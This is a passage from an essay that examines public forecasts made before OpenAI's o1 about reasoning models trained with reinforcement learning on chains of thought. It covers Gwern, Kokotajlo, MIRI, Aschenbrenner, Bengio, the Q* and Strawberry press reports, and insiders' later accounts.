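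One forum discussion did go beyond prompting. The title of the post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, uses Christiano's word for combining many calls to a weak model into something better. A commenter proposed the other half of his loop, "a sort of distillation step". The amplified GPT-3 would carry out an algorithm in dialogue and then write code that does the same thing. In Christiano's scheme, as in AlphaGo Zero, training puts the improvement back into the network. The commenter's proposal would have put it into a program instead, leaving GPT-3 unchanged.

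The discoveries of 2020 therefore support only a claim about prompting, that a model should reason before it answers. They were public, but only people reading the right anonymous threads that summer would have learned of them, and Gwern counts several later "rediscoveries", including the scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers. Their main value to forecasters was as a reason to suspect that large models had other undiscovered abilities, since nobody had predicted this one before OpenAI released the model.

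### Gwern's toy model

Gwern explains the effect with a short calculation. Suppose a problem takes $n$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $P$, and a mistake in any step makes everything after it wrong. The chance of a correct final answer is then

$$P^n$$

His example is a problem with five steps. At 90% per step the model solves about 60% of such problems, and at 99% it solves 95%. He adds that getting the same improvement by training a larger model, and still asking for the answer outright, might take more than ten times the scale. The same formula gives larger differences for longer problems:

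| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Writing the steps out raises $P$ because each one becomes a small, familiar task, like the single-digit sums in Nye and colleagues' scratchpads.

The formula also explains why small models gain little from chains of thought. A model that gets 90% of steps right will fail nearly every 50-step problem whether or not it writes the steps down, so a test shows no gain. Gwern uses "hidden scaling" for the opposite case, in which larger models may do no better than smaller ones on a test with ordinary prompts, yet improve steeply once the prompt asks for reasoning. On one logic task, Google's PaLM models scored 50%, no better than guessing, until the prompt included chains of thought. Gwern concludes that "sampling can show the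 presence of knowledge but not the absence", meaning that a wrong answer to one prompt does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

In hindsight, the table makes o1's jump less mysterious. If an AIME problem takes twenty steps (an invented figure), GPT-4o's score of 9.3% corresponds to about 89% reliability per step, and o1's 74.4% to about 98.5%. Making roughly one-eighth as many mistakes per step would take a model from failing the exam to doing very well on it. Someone who took the formula seriously in 2022 could have expected modest improvements in reliability to produce sudden large gains on hard mathematics. Gwern did not state that conclusion, and the formula doesn't cover what would improve reliability.

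It also leaves out something important. In the toy model extra steps can only hurt, unless they make the others easier, because each is one more chance to go wrong. Reasoning models, however, check their work and go back. Let $c$ be the chance that the model notices a wrong step and repairs it before moving on. The chance that a step ends up right is then

$$P' = P + (1-P)\,c$$

If $P$ and $c$ are both 90%, $P'$ is 99%, and the success rate on a 50-step problem rises from 0.5% to 61%. Checking can therefore be well worth the time it takes.

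### What Gwern wrote about training

Gwern speculates that models do not write out their reasoning unless asked because they have learned to imitate ordinary text, in which people seldom do so. GPT-3 and PaLM carry no memory from one prediction to the next apart from the text itself, so they must use their own output as scratch paper. Without a prompt to do this, they try to give the answer immediately and guess wrong. If he is right, prompting is a workaround, and the direct remedy is to change this behavior by training.

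*NN Inner Monologue* describes such training as already under way. Gwern lists fine-tuning a model on its own monologues, "possibly repeatedly", as one way to extend the technique, and STaR does this. He writes that "as of 2023" training on text generated this way had become standard and had produced large capability gains, and that "the limits of self-training & exploration are unknown".

That is a shrewd summary of the field at the time, when training a model on its own reasoning had already produced large gains and nobody knew where they would stop. It is a weak prediction because it gives no size or date, and it does not mention RL, although "exploration" is an RL researcher's word for trying things to find out what works. The statement that the limits are unknown also could not turn out false, since it would have held up even if self-training had stalled the next year.

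Its date is also uncertain. Gwern revises his pages continually, and the wording here is from a July 2026 copy. His directory lists the page under 2021, but the text refers to work from 2022 and to the state of things in 2023, so he has certainly rewritten it since. He added the label "As of 2023" himself, so it doesn't prove that outsiders could read the sentence before September 2024. The toy model has the same problem, though its exact date matters little because the arithmetic is elementary. The 2020 discoveries are dated more reliably because the posts themselves carry dates.

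### Kokotajlo's history of the future

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, three months before the scratchpad paper and three years before o1. He wrote it as a history of the next five years, working out what would plausibly follow from each year and making up details where necessary.

He used "prompt programming" to mean writing prompts the way one writes code, to make a model carry out a procedure. He used "bureaucracy" to mean an arrangement of many calls to a model, in which one call might plan, another do the work and a third review it. In his story, the first prompt programming libraries and the first bureaucracies appear in 2022 but are not yet very useful. In the chapter on 2025, developers are no longer excited by bigger models, because models already have trillions of parameters. They are excited about "making them run longer in bureaucracies of various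 designs before giving answers" and about working out how to train the bureaucracies to generalise better.

The second half of that sentence, about training the arrangement, matters most. The first half, about running a model longer in some clever arrangement, is a prediction about prompting, and Tree of Thoughts came close to fulfilling it in 2023. Kokotajlo also had RL in mind. In the same chapter, developers make a large pretrained model one part of a bigger system, train the whole system with RL, and get a program that plays Diplomacy as well as human experts.

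He therefore made three of the five claims about o1: a model would work longer before answering, developers would use RL to train it to do so, and this would happen around 2025. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. He did not estimate the size of the gain or say that results would keep improving with more thinking. He posted the essay publicly before he joined OpenAI in 2022, so he was not passing on its plans. Few statements from before 2022 predicted the timing as accurately, and none of the papers about training models on their own reasoning gave a year.

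The mechanism is a looser match. Kokotajlo's bureaucracies consist of separate calls that somebody has organised, whereas o1 writes a single chain of thought and organises it as it goes. He has since argued that he had both in mind. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him for the magazine Asterisk, and he said that he had reasoned from one obvious step to the next. Once a model predicted text well, developers would train it to generate text well, which would give a chatbot, and then train it to write a lot of text on the way to a better answer. He said this last step is basically chain of thought, which his essay called "notes to self", and that bureaucracies came after it. He gave this account after he turned out to be right, so the 2021 essay should carry more weight, and it is good enough evidence without the interview.

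In the same interview, Kokotajlo said he had been "totally wrong" to imagine that developers would literally add games to the training of language models. They instead built RL environments out of mathematics, coding and web research problems. Meta's Cicero, which Noam Brown helped build, could play Diplomacy competitively in 2022, three years earlier than a program did in his story. According to Kokotajlo, its developers kept it anonymous because opponents who knew that it was an AI might have talked it into giving up its position.

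Kokotajlo's other misses affect how much credit he deserves for the hit. He expected no substantially bigger models in 2024, but Collier pointed out that companies trained some. He expected the chip shortage to ease, but it got worse. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda and rival political factions with their own separate technology by 2026, and conceded that he had basically missed this. He correctly predicted that excitement about chatbots would build through 2023. He also predicted American restrictions on chips for China, though he placed them in 2024 and they came in 2022. Anyone who writes a five-year story with dozens of claims will get some of them right. Kokotajlo said that he had never been confident of every detail and that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

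Still, he arrived at the sentence about running models longer by asking what developers would naturally try next once bigger models were no longer their main focus. That makes it better evidence of foresight than a lucky guess about trade policy, though weaker than a forecast with a probability attached.

### Paying people to write thoughts

In November 2021 MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project offered to pay for transcripts of text adventures like those in AI Dungeon. Before each passage of the story, the writer had to set down what a human game master would be thinking, such as what the player was paying attention to and where the tension in the plot lay. MIRI offered $20,000 each for the first ten long transcripts and a further $1 million for anyone who could show how to produce them at scale.

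MIRI wanted to train a language model on the annotated transcripts so that it would write out its thoughts before continuing the story. It hypothesized that such a model would be easier to understand. It acknowledged that the model might also become more capable, but said this was not the goal.

In the same month as the scratchpad paper, MIRI proposed training a model to imitate thoughts that people had written for it. MIRI did not foresee the use of RL, which lets a model produce such thoughts itself whenever there is a way to check the result. The human-written transcripts were expensive, at $20,000 each, which was a weakness of the plan. But an adventure story has no correct ending to reward, so human examples were the natural choice.

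MIRI's reason for wanting visible thoughts has held up better than its method. OpenAI later gave a similar reason, the chance to monitor the model, for leaving o1's chain of thought unedited. MIRI foresaw why people would want to read a model's reasoning, but it did not predict that making the reasoning visible would also make it much better.

### Aschenbrenner's overhang

The most detailed statement before o1 was Aschenbrenner's 165-page *Situational Awareness* (2024), published on 4 June, a little over three months before the model's release. He argued that AI systems able to do the work of an AI researcher were "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He divided progress into three sources: more compute, algorithms that get more out of the same compute, and "unhobbling" gains, which are simple changes that release abilities a trained model already has. One of his examples was chain-of-thought prompting,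 which he thought could be worth a more than tenfold increase in training compute on mathematics and reasoning problems, in line with the estimate by Davidson's team.

He compared language models to someone who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. That person would do badly, and until recently people had used the models in just this way. He thought the models were still hobbled, in part because they "still mostly don't think before they speak". In a footnote, he added that people were working on this and linked to Quiet-STaR.

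He called the biggest opportunity a "test-time compute overhang". GPT-4, he wrote, could use only some hundreds of tokens coherently in a chain of thought, equivalent to a few minutes of human thinking. Newer models could read very long texts but could not write long ones without getting stuck or going off track. He converted longer chains of thought into human working time, assuming a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The first three columns below follow his table. The last two apply ratios of test-time to training compute, using 1.2 OOM of test-time compute per OOM of training compute from Jones's Hex programs and 1.5 from the middle of Epoch's range.

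| Tokens of thinking | Like a person working for | More thinking than GPT-4 | Worth in training, at Jones's rate | Worth in training, at Epoch's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hundreds | a few minutes | | | |
| thousands | half an hour | 10 times | 7 times | 5 times |
| tens of thousands | half a workday | 100 times | 46 times | 22 times |
| hundreds of thousands | a workweek | 1,000 times | 316 times | 100 times |
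| millions | several months | 10,000 times | 2,150 times | 460 times |

Aschenbrenner used Jones's rate, rounded down, and wrote that four orders of magnitude (OOM) more thinking might equal three OOM more training, which was "very roughly" the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By his own count, training compute had grown by only 1.5 to 2 OOM between those models, so the comparison works only if better algorithms supplied the rest. He also made the calculation conditional on the relationship, which was measured on a board game, holding for language models.

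Redwood Research's later objection applies to the lower rows of the table, since a person who works on something for months is usually doing a bigger job, not thinking longer about the same question. o1 became known for its results on the AIME, which gives contestants three hours for fifteen problems. That is twelve minutes each, or 1,200 tokens at 100 tokens a minute, which puts the exam in the second row of the table, one step above GPT-4. Ord later found that Anthropic's first reasoning model made good use of chains of thought up to thirty times longer than before, between one and two OOM. The first reasoning models therefore used part of the overhang that Aschenbrenner described, and the exams he could have checked involved only the smallest part of it.

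### A small amount of RL

Aschenbrenner also tentatively suggested how a model would learn to think longer: "Perhaps a small amount of RL helps a model learn to error correct". He suggested that it might also learn to make plans and search over possible solutions. He thought the model already had most of the raw ability and needed only a few extra skills to hold a long line of reasoning together. He compared the missing part to System 2 and described it as an outer loop that would steer the model through long problems.

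Aschenbrenner argues for a new kind of training in a footnote, more convincingly than in the sentence it supports. Models learn from the internet, which contains almost no complete records of someone's thoughts over a month of work on a project, so they cannot learn that thinking by imitation. Gwern's observation that people seldom show their working is similar, but it concerns a single sum rather than a whole project. MIRI had tried to buy the missing text, but Aschenbrenner expected models to learn the skill through training without it.

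He also discussed RL as a possible answer to a shortage of training data. Companies had already trained on much of the internet, and he warned that progress might stall once they ran out of text. He pointed to the first AlphaGo, which learned from the games of human experts and then surpassed them by playing millions of games against itself. Language models had only been through the first stage, and he thought finding "the equivalent of step 2" was a key research problem that might bring huge gains if solved. He compared a language model in training to a student who skims a mathematics textbook at great speed, while a person who wants to understand it stops, works the problems, fails and tries again. He named self-play, RL and artificially generated text as the approaches companies were rumoured to be trying.

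OpenAI's description of o1 three months later fits this well, and the checking and backtracking that R1-Zero learned is the error correction he had in mind. His "small amount" is harder to judge. OpenAI described large-scale RL, and its chart shows accuracy still rising with more RL compute, which he had not predicted. But he used "unhobbling" for methods that often need only a fraction of pretraining compute, so he may have meant small compared with pretraining.

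The passage makes four of the five claims, though with hedges. Models would think at length, RL would teach them to, gains would continue as thinking increased by several orders of magnitude, and the total gain might equal that from three orders of magnitude more training. It omits the fifth claim, a date for reasoning itself, but he predicted that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and that by 2027 they would look less like chatbots and more like colleagues who can work alone for weeks. He also warned that the error bars were large and that unhobbling might not go as far as he hoped.

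One of his smaller forecasts is easier to check. He expected GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, to fall "in the next generation or two". Specialists with doctorates score about 80% on it, and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, had reached about 60% by voting among 32 attempts. The finished o1, which OpenAI released six months later, that December, scored 75.7% according to DeepSeek's comparison, closing most of the gap with the specialists in one generation. He gave no reason for expecting longer thinking in particular to close the gap, so the result supports his general optimism more than his argument about the overhang.

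### How much he may have known

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until it fired him in April 2024, shortly before he published the essay. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critique that appeared before o1, identifies him as a former member of the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he says OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which the company considered a leak.

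He wrote at the front of the essay that everything in it came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". The gossip is a large exception, because in San Francisco in the spring of 2024 it included whatever OpenAI's employees told their friends. The press had reported on the company's Q\* project the previous November. He dedicated the essay to Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and thanked Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team together, for formative discussions.

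A well-read outsider could have made Aschenbrenner's argument about the overhang in June 2024, because every part of it had a public source. Jones had published the trade-off between training and test-time compute, Epoch had applied the idea to language models, Lightman and colleagues had suggested RL, and Quiet-STaR had appeared in March. McLaughlin came close to the same argument that month in his essay about chess programs. Someone who knew what OpenAI was building would also have had reason to give fewer hints than Aschenbrenner did, and might have written "will" where he wrote "perhaps".

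None of this shows what he knew. If he had seen early results, his essay would read much the same, because a careful former employee would support the idea with public sources and leave the rest out. The sources of his confidence matter more here than they do for a writer like Kokotajlo, who named the year 2025 when he was outside the company and had no inside information.

The statements are also not fully independent of one another. In the footnote on the missing records of human thought, Aschenbrenner quotes a joke from his private correspondence with Gwern, in which a depressed neural network complains that it has a brain the size of a galaxy and must predict misspelled answers on benchmarks. People who write to each other tend to reach the same conclusions, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among the same number of strangers. Aschenbrenner's essay is strong evidence that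 people in San Francisco were discussing RL for longer reasoning by June 2024, but much weaker evidence that someone with no connection to the companies would have expected o1 that autumn.

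## Talks, interviews and press reports

Some of the "SF-gossip" that Aschenbrenner drew on had been in the news for half a year. In November 2023 Reuters and The Information reported on an OpenAI project called Q\*, and readers tried to work out what it was. They had plenty of material to draw on, because prominent researchers had argued in talks and interviews since 2019 that AI systems should think more slowly, though very few of those researchers had explained how to train a system to do it.

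### Bengio's keynote on System 2

The best-known early talk came nearly five years before o1. On 11 December 2019, Yoshua Bengio gave *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in Vancouver. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. On one slide he sorted thinking into two columns, labelled "Current DL" and "Future DL" (for deep learning). The first column was System 1, which is intuitive, fast, unconscious and habitual. The second was System 2, which is slow, logical and sequential, uses language, and does the planning and reasoning.

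He also asked whether continuing to enlarge the data sets, models and computers would be enough, and he evidently doubted it. The systems of 2019 needed too many examples, relied on people to supply labels, and made stupid errors. In the abstract, Bengio named two tools that might help: soft attention, which lets a network decide which parts of its input to weigh most heavily, and deep reinforcement learning. He expected them to lead to new network designs and new ways of training.

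Bengio's description loosely fits o1, which reasons slowly and sequentially in words and which OpenAI trained with RL. But he offered RL as a promising tool for System 2 tasks in general, and neither his abstract nor his two-column slide describes a model that writes out its reasoning and earns a reward for the answer. Reasoning also did not need a new network. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the transformer (the standard design for language models, built on soft attention) and helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, described them in *Learning Powerful Models* (2025) as "the same models" as before, usually transformers, which write some tokens for themselves before they answer.

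Bengio named the right goal before GPT-3 existed. AIhub's *Watch the invited talks (and much more) from #NeurIPS2019* (2019) made the recording of his lecture public two days after he gave it, and TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reported on the lecture before the end of the month. *SlidesLive-recorded talks by Yoshua Bengio* also lists a February 2020 lecture on "Deep Learning for System 2 Processing". By then the goal was widely known, so later speakers get little credit for repeating it.

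### Two OpenAI researchers in November 2023

Kaiser spoke by video from California to a technology event in Denmark on 9 November 2023. In the published abstract of *Deep Learning Decade*, Kaiser (2023) promised to show how the field had changed in ten years, to demonstrate GPT-4, and to discuss how the past decade helps researchers "decide what to focus on in the future". He mentioned neither reasoning nor RL in it, so the abstract is not evidence that he predicted reasoning models, whatever he told the audience about training chains of thought.

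Kaiser may have had reasons to be vague. In his 2025 talk, he said OpenAI had worked on its first reasoning model for a few years before releasing it. Noam Brown has said that the results that convinced him came in October or November 2023, around the time of the Danish keynote.

Two weeks after Kaiser's talk, Andrej Karpathy, another researcher then at OpenAI, posted a one-hour introduction to language models on YouTube. He had first given it as an unrecorded talk at an AI security summit. According to his description of the video, reproduced in Upcarta's *Intro to Large Language Models* (2023), so many people told him they liked the talk that he tidied the slides and recorded a new version over Thanksgiving. Willison (2023) recommended the video in a link blog post titled *23rd November 2023*.

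One chapter of Karpathy's talk is titled "Thinking, System 1/2" and another "Self-improvement, LLM AlphaGo". According to notes in Seven Mental's *System 1 vs System 2*, Karpathy's core claim on the first subject is that language models have only System 1, because they use about the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is. Nye and colleagues had blamed poor arithmetic on this fixed computation in 2021, and Brown had complained about it on the Imbue podcast nine months before the talk. The second title refers to the step that took AlphaGo beyond the human games it had first learned from.

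Karpathy's public video from late November 2023 covered both halves of o1, longer thinking and training that goes beyond imitation. They appear as separate chapters, which suggests that he presented them as two research directions rather than one method. He worked at OpenAI at the time, so the video is weak evidence of what someone without access to the company would have expected.

### DeepMind's announced plan

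The most definite public statement by the head of a laboratory came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In an interview published by Wired on 26 June 2023, he described Gemini, the language model his company was building to compete with ChatGPT, as "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. According to the article's opening, reprinted in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind's CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT*, the purpose was to give the model new abilities such as planning and problem solving. The Decoder, a German news site on AI, identified the AlphaGo techniques as reinforcement learning and tree search.

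Hassabis went further than Bengio did in his lecture. He named a product, then months away, that would have the new abilities, and a proven family of methods that would supply them. He repeated the idea early in 2024 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Demis Hassabis*, whose notes describe the subject as adding search, planning and "AlphaZero type training" on top of language models.

Nearly fifteen months before o1, Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, announced that Gemini would combine AlphaGo's techniques with a large language model. The plan was sound, but Gemini came out in December 2023 as an ordinary language model. The hosts of Latent Space listed Google DeepMind among the laboratories that followed OpenAI into reasoning models.

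Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg called language models "world models of a kind" in an October 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, and said that creative problem solving also requires search. His example was move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which most experts first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had rated the move unlikely but plausible, then found by searching that it was very strong, so it had not copied the move from human games. Legg concluded that real creativity comes from looking through many possibilities for such "hidden gems".

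Legg's prediction depends on the program recognising a good idea when it finds one, which is much harder in a half-finished argument than in a game of Go. He also didn't mention training. He predicted that search would be valuable, but R1 later worked without a search tree.

In January 2024, Sam Altman said on Bill Gates's podcast that reasoning might be the most important area of progress over the next two years and that GPT-4 could reason only in very limited ways. He added that if someone asks GPT-4 a question 10,000 times, one of the answers is probably good, but the model can't identify it. Cobbe and colleagues had built their verifier in 2021 to solve this problem. As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman knew what the company was working on, so his remarks are better evidence of its priorities than of his foresight.

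| Speaker | Date | Available to outsiders before o1 | Longer thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 11 December 2019 | slides and recording | named as the goal | named as a tool |
| Hassabis | 26 June 2023 | printed interview | as planning | yes, by way of AlphaGo |
| Legg | October 2023 | published interview | as search | no |
| Kaiser | 9 November 2023 | abstract | no | no |
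| Karpathy | November 2023 | video | yes | by comparison with AlphaGo |
| Altman | January 2024 | podcast | named as the goal | no |

In these sources, none of the six proposed rewarding a model for the reasoning it writes. Hassabis came closest, because he wanted to apply AlphaGo's training, a form of RL, to a language model. But a listener could equally have taken him to mean a search program built around Gemini.

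### The Q\* leak

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back within days. On 22 November The Information reported that OpenAI had made a technical breakthrough that would let it build far more powerful models, and that the new system, Q\* (pronounced "Q star"), could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before. Reuters reported the same day that Q\* could do mathematics at the level of grade-school students, and that several OpenAI employees had written to the board to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Both outlets linked the breakthrough to the dismissal.

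OpenAI did not confirm the reports. A spokesperson told The Verge that Mira Murati, then a senior executive, had told employees what the media reports were about but had not commented on their accuracy. Several people described this as a denial, but the statement did not dispute the reports. When The Verge asked Altman about Q\* a week later, he declined to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak", which suggests the reports were not invented.

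The claim, as the newspapers worded it, was also surprisingly modest. Six months earlier, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had published a system that solved most of a sample of competition problems, which are far harder than grade-school maths. A grade-school result could only be news if it came from a new method, a much smaller model or much less human help. The reporters' sources had passed on the result without the detail that would have explained the excitement. Readers who took the story literally had good reason to be unimpressed, and sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that it amounted to much.

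The core of the report has held up. OpenAI did have a new approach, it showed first in mathematics, and the timing matches Brown's account. In Latent Space's 2025 interview, Brown said that he and his colleagues had seen gradual "signs of life", and that around October or November 2023 he became convinced they had found the new paradigm. Altman had also hinted at a discovery at a public event shortly before his dismissal. He said he had been in the room four times in OpenAI's history when researchers pushed back "the frontier of discovery", most recently within the previous couple of weeks. He didn't name the discovery, so the match with Brown's date may be a coincidence.

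The claim that concern over Q\* led to Altman's dismissal has held up badly. Reuters said it had been unable to review the letter. In a reconstruction written soon afterwards, Timothy Lee found no later reporting that connected the two. Accounts of why Ilya Sutskever turned against Altman and then changed his mind dealt with relations inside the company.

### How readers reconstructed the method

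Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, had no inside sources. In *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*, published in Understanding AI, he reasoned forward from existing research. He covered chain-of-thought prompting, then Cobbe's verifiers and Lightman's step-by-step labels, and used a puzzle to show what was missing.

In one puzzle, GPT-4 had to seat fifteen wedding guests at five tables of three, and many of the guests refused to sit with certain others. It filled the first three tables and then got stuck, because Henry, Margaret and Louise all needed separate tables and only two were left. Lee thought that no particular step was to blame, but GPT-4 had seated Grant with Ingrid, whom Grant wanted to avoid, and a verifier that checked each step could have caught this. His general point still holds, because in puzzles like this every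 choice can obey the rules and the seating can still fail later. The only way forward then is to go back and change an earlier choice.

Lee therefore expected some form of tree search. He wrote that combining OpenAI's generator and verifier with Tree of Thoughts would produce a system much like AlphaGo, with one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. He pointed out that DeepMind had used the letter Q both for AlphaGo's estimate of how good a move is and for the corresponding function in its Atari programs. He also took OpenAI's hiring of Brown as a clue, since Brown had said he would try to generalize the methods from games, even if that made answers 1,000 times more expensive. Lee guessed that OpenAI wanted to give a language model AlphaGo's kind of search, and preferably to train the combination by RL.

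That was a good guess for someone working only from public papers. He was right about the training method and the man, but wrong about the search tree, at least for R1 and, as far as anyone can tell, for o1. He expected a search tree because, although he considered that GPT-4 might backtrack simply by writing more text, he decided that this "wouldn't scale well". He thought a better system would have a backspace key, so that it could delete a bad step and try again, and would keep a record of the combinations it had tried.

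Reasoning models backtrack in the way Lee rejected, leaving their failed attempts in the text. This uses more tokens, but it partly solves a problem that Lee considered more fundamental. He argued that a person at a whiteboard learns something from each failure, whereas a trained network is frozen, and Tree of Thoughts even removes information when it jumps from one branch to another. He suspected that a general reasoning system would need a deeper change in design. In a long chain of thought, the model's parameters stay the same, but it can read its earlier failures, and they influence what it writes next. Erasing those failures with a backspace key would have removed the most useful part of the text.

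Lee also worried that the model would need something like AlphaGo's self-play, and therefore a way to check solutions automatically. OpenAI had still been paying people to judge steps in May 2023, so he thought any breakthrough must have come since then. Earlier in the article, though, he had noted that final answers were already easy to check because the data set included them. Uesato and colleagues had found a year before that rewarding final answers worked about as well as rewarding steps. Lee described most of the method that DeepSeek later published, but he wrongly thought it required automatic checking of the steps.

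Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reached a similar conclusion within days of the leak. He hypothesized that Q\* searched over reasoning steps, as in Tree of Thoughts, scored each step with a process reward model, and used the scores for RL. He too was right about RL but expected two components that R1 did not use, tree search and a process reward model. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and Brown's former colleague, made a less specific guess that has held up better. He tweeted that Q\* was probably "OpenAI attempts at planning" and that the company had "pretty much hired Noam Brown to work on that".

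Other people tried to work out what Q\* was from its name. Some read it as a cross between Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method, and A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a graph. One reader found a published algorithm called Q\* search. A critic objected that guessing in public might help other companies copy a dangerous discovery, but withdrew the objection as pointless because so many people were doing it.

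### "We all knew it has to work somehow"

The most useful comment on the leak, apparently by Gwern, appeared in one of these forum threads. It was a reply to someone who argued that DeepMind knew far more about RL than OpenAI, and that other companies would soon catch up if Q\* was just a simple application of RL to language models.

The commenter replied that a simple method can still be hard to find. People had struggled for years to apply RL to language models. According to the commenter, everyone who had worked with such models since GPT-2 knew that prompting one and taking its most likely next word was a terrible way to use it, yet it "somehow manages to work better than almost anything else". Sutskever had been trying self-play and mathematics since GPT-2, and the public results had been slow and incremental. Learning that some kind of self-play or search worked was therefore of little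 help to a competitor. "We all knew it has to work somehow", the commenter wrote, and the value lay in the details that kept training from diverging or reaching a plateau.

He said the details are so hard to get right because neural networks tend to work a little even when the researcher has made a mistake, so a badly broken method can look promising for a long time. DeepSeek's early trials, in which answers got longer and then turned repetitive, show how this might happen. A team that sees a modest gain can't easily tell whether it has a bad idea or a good idea with a bug.

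He also predicted that once the method was known, people would dig up obscure earlier papers and claim that "we knew it all along". He said this had already happened with AlphaZero, when DeepMind invented expert iteration from scratch and everyone could then name a dozen papers it supposedly drew on. The warning applies to STaR and the other papers that now look like steps towards o1. They came out before o1, but nobody collects the papers from the same years on dozens of other promising directions that led nowhere.

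The commenter said he had expected "someone somewhere" to solve the problem within a few years of GPT-3, though he had not expected it to be OpenAI. The timing was about right, since GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and o1 in 2024, but he mentioned this expectation only after the leak, which makes it weaker evidence of a prediction.

His opponent was partly right about catching up. DeepSeek published R1 fourteen months after the Q\* reports but only four months after OpenAI announced o1. The commenter had said that the speed would depend on how much OpenAI leaked or published, and pointed out that OpenAI had described GPT-3 in enough detail for others to copy, but not GPT-4. OpenAI published very little about how it trained o1. It did disclose that the method was RL on a chain of thought, that accuracy kept rising, and how high it got. This may have helped other laboratories more than he allowed, because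 it showed them that the idea was worth a large training run.

### The Strawberry report

Reuters reported on the project again in July 2024, two months before o1's release, this time under the name Strawberry. Citing a source and an internal OpenAI document from May, the agency reported that Strawberry, formerly known inside OpenAI as Q\*, was meant to give the company's models advanced reasoning. It involved a special form of post-training, which is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text. One source likened the method to STaR.

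According to the document, OpenAI also wanted its models to plan ahead and browse the internet on their own to do what it called "deep research". A source told Reuters that OpenAI had tested a system that scored over 90% on MATH, the set of competition problems that Lightman had used, but Reuters could not establish whether this system was Strawberry.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted its models to see and understand the world more as people do, and that the industry shared a belief that these systems would improve at reasoning over time. The spokesperson did not address Strawberry directly.

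Nearly all of this proved right. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH. The comparison with STaR also fits, since OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. The research agent came later, as o1 could not browse the web at its release and OpenAI introduced a product called Deep Research the following February.

The Reuters story in July gave the most accurate public account before September 2024 of what was coming, including the kind of training. It was accurate because Reuters had access to inside information, so it doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the result. A reader who took the story seriously and looked up STaR would have known roughly what OpenAI was about to announce, though not how large the gain would be.

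### What insiders later said they had believed

Since o1's release, several people at OpenAI have described what they thought beforehand. Brown's account is the most detailed, and part of it counts against him as a forecaster. He told Latent Space that he had a meal with Sutskever in late 2021, and Sutskever asked when he expected artificial general intelligence. Brown said it was quite far away because language models, though general, had no general way of reasoning, and enlarging them would become unaffordable before it produced superintelligence. He thought finding such a method would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that something more was needed, but said that maybe it wasn't that hard.

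Brown now says he was "convinced incorrectly" about how long it would take. On a podcast in February 2023, he said that more computation when answering would bring huge gains. He was right about its value, but that statement may not have been a prediction that the gains would come soon. Fourteen months earlier he had expected a long wait, and on the podcast he gave no date that would show he had changed his mind. His admission is fairly credible, because people rarely invent memories in which they were wrong.

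Brown's account suggests that Sutskever was the better forecaster, at least in private. When Brown joined OpenAI, he read internal documents from 2021, 2022 and earlier, and was impressed by how clearly Sutskever had seen what was needed. The podcast's hosts mention a rumour that Sutskever ran a project in 2021, codenamed GPT-Zero, to explore test-time compute. Asked why that attempt had failed, Brown said it had worked in many ways and that later work had built on it.

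Sutskever was far less specific in public. In *The Future of Deep Learning*, a clip of him speaking at Stanford dated 26 April 2023, Sutskever (2023) said that progress from scaling would slow because data centres take time to build, but that improvements "in many layers of the stack" would make up for it. He was certain that researchers would discover new properties of deep learning, but found it harder to say what the result would look like. Asked what the next frontier was, he said there would be lots of them and that finding one others had missed would be very fruitful. By Brown's account, he had such a frontier in mind and had written about it inside the company, but his public remarks revealed nothing about reasoning.

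In a 2025 talk, Kaiser gave a reason for the search. He said that between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, he and his colleagues checked how models improved with size on GSM8K. The best model scored about 35%, and the trend suggested that reaching 60% would take hundreds of trillions of parameters. The internet does not have enough text to train a model that large, so they looked for a way to make models more powerful without making them larger.

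This reason was already public. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated in 2021 that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the same problems. If the 35% belongs to GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, a straight line on a logarithmic scale from there to Cobbe's figure gives

$$\frac{80-35}{\log_{10}(10^{16} / 1.75\times10^{11})} \approx 9.5 \text{ points for each tenfold increase in size}$$

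At that rate a model reaches 60% at roughly 80 trillion parameters, which is within a few-fold of the figure Kaiser recalled, so he was probably remembering the same trend. Cobbe's paper gave outside readers the same reason to try something new that OpenAI's researchers had, and it proposed verifiers.

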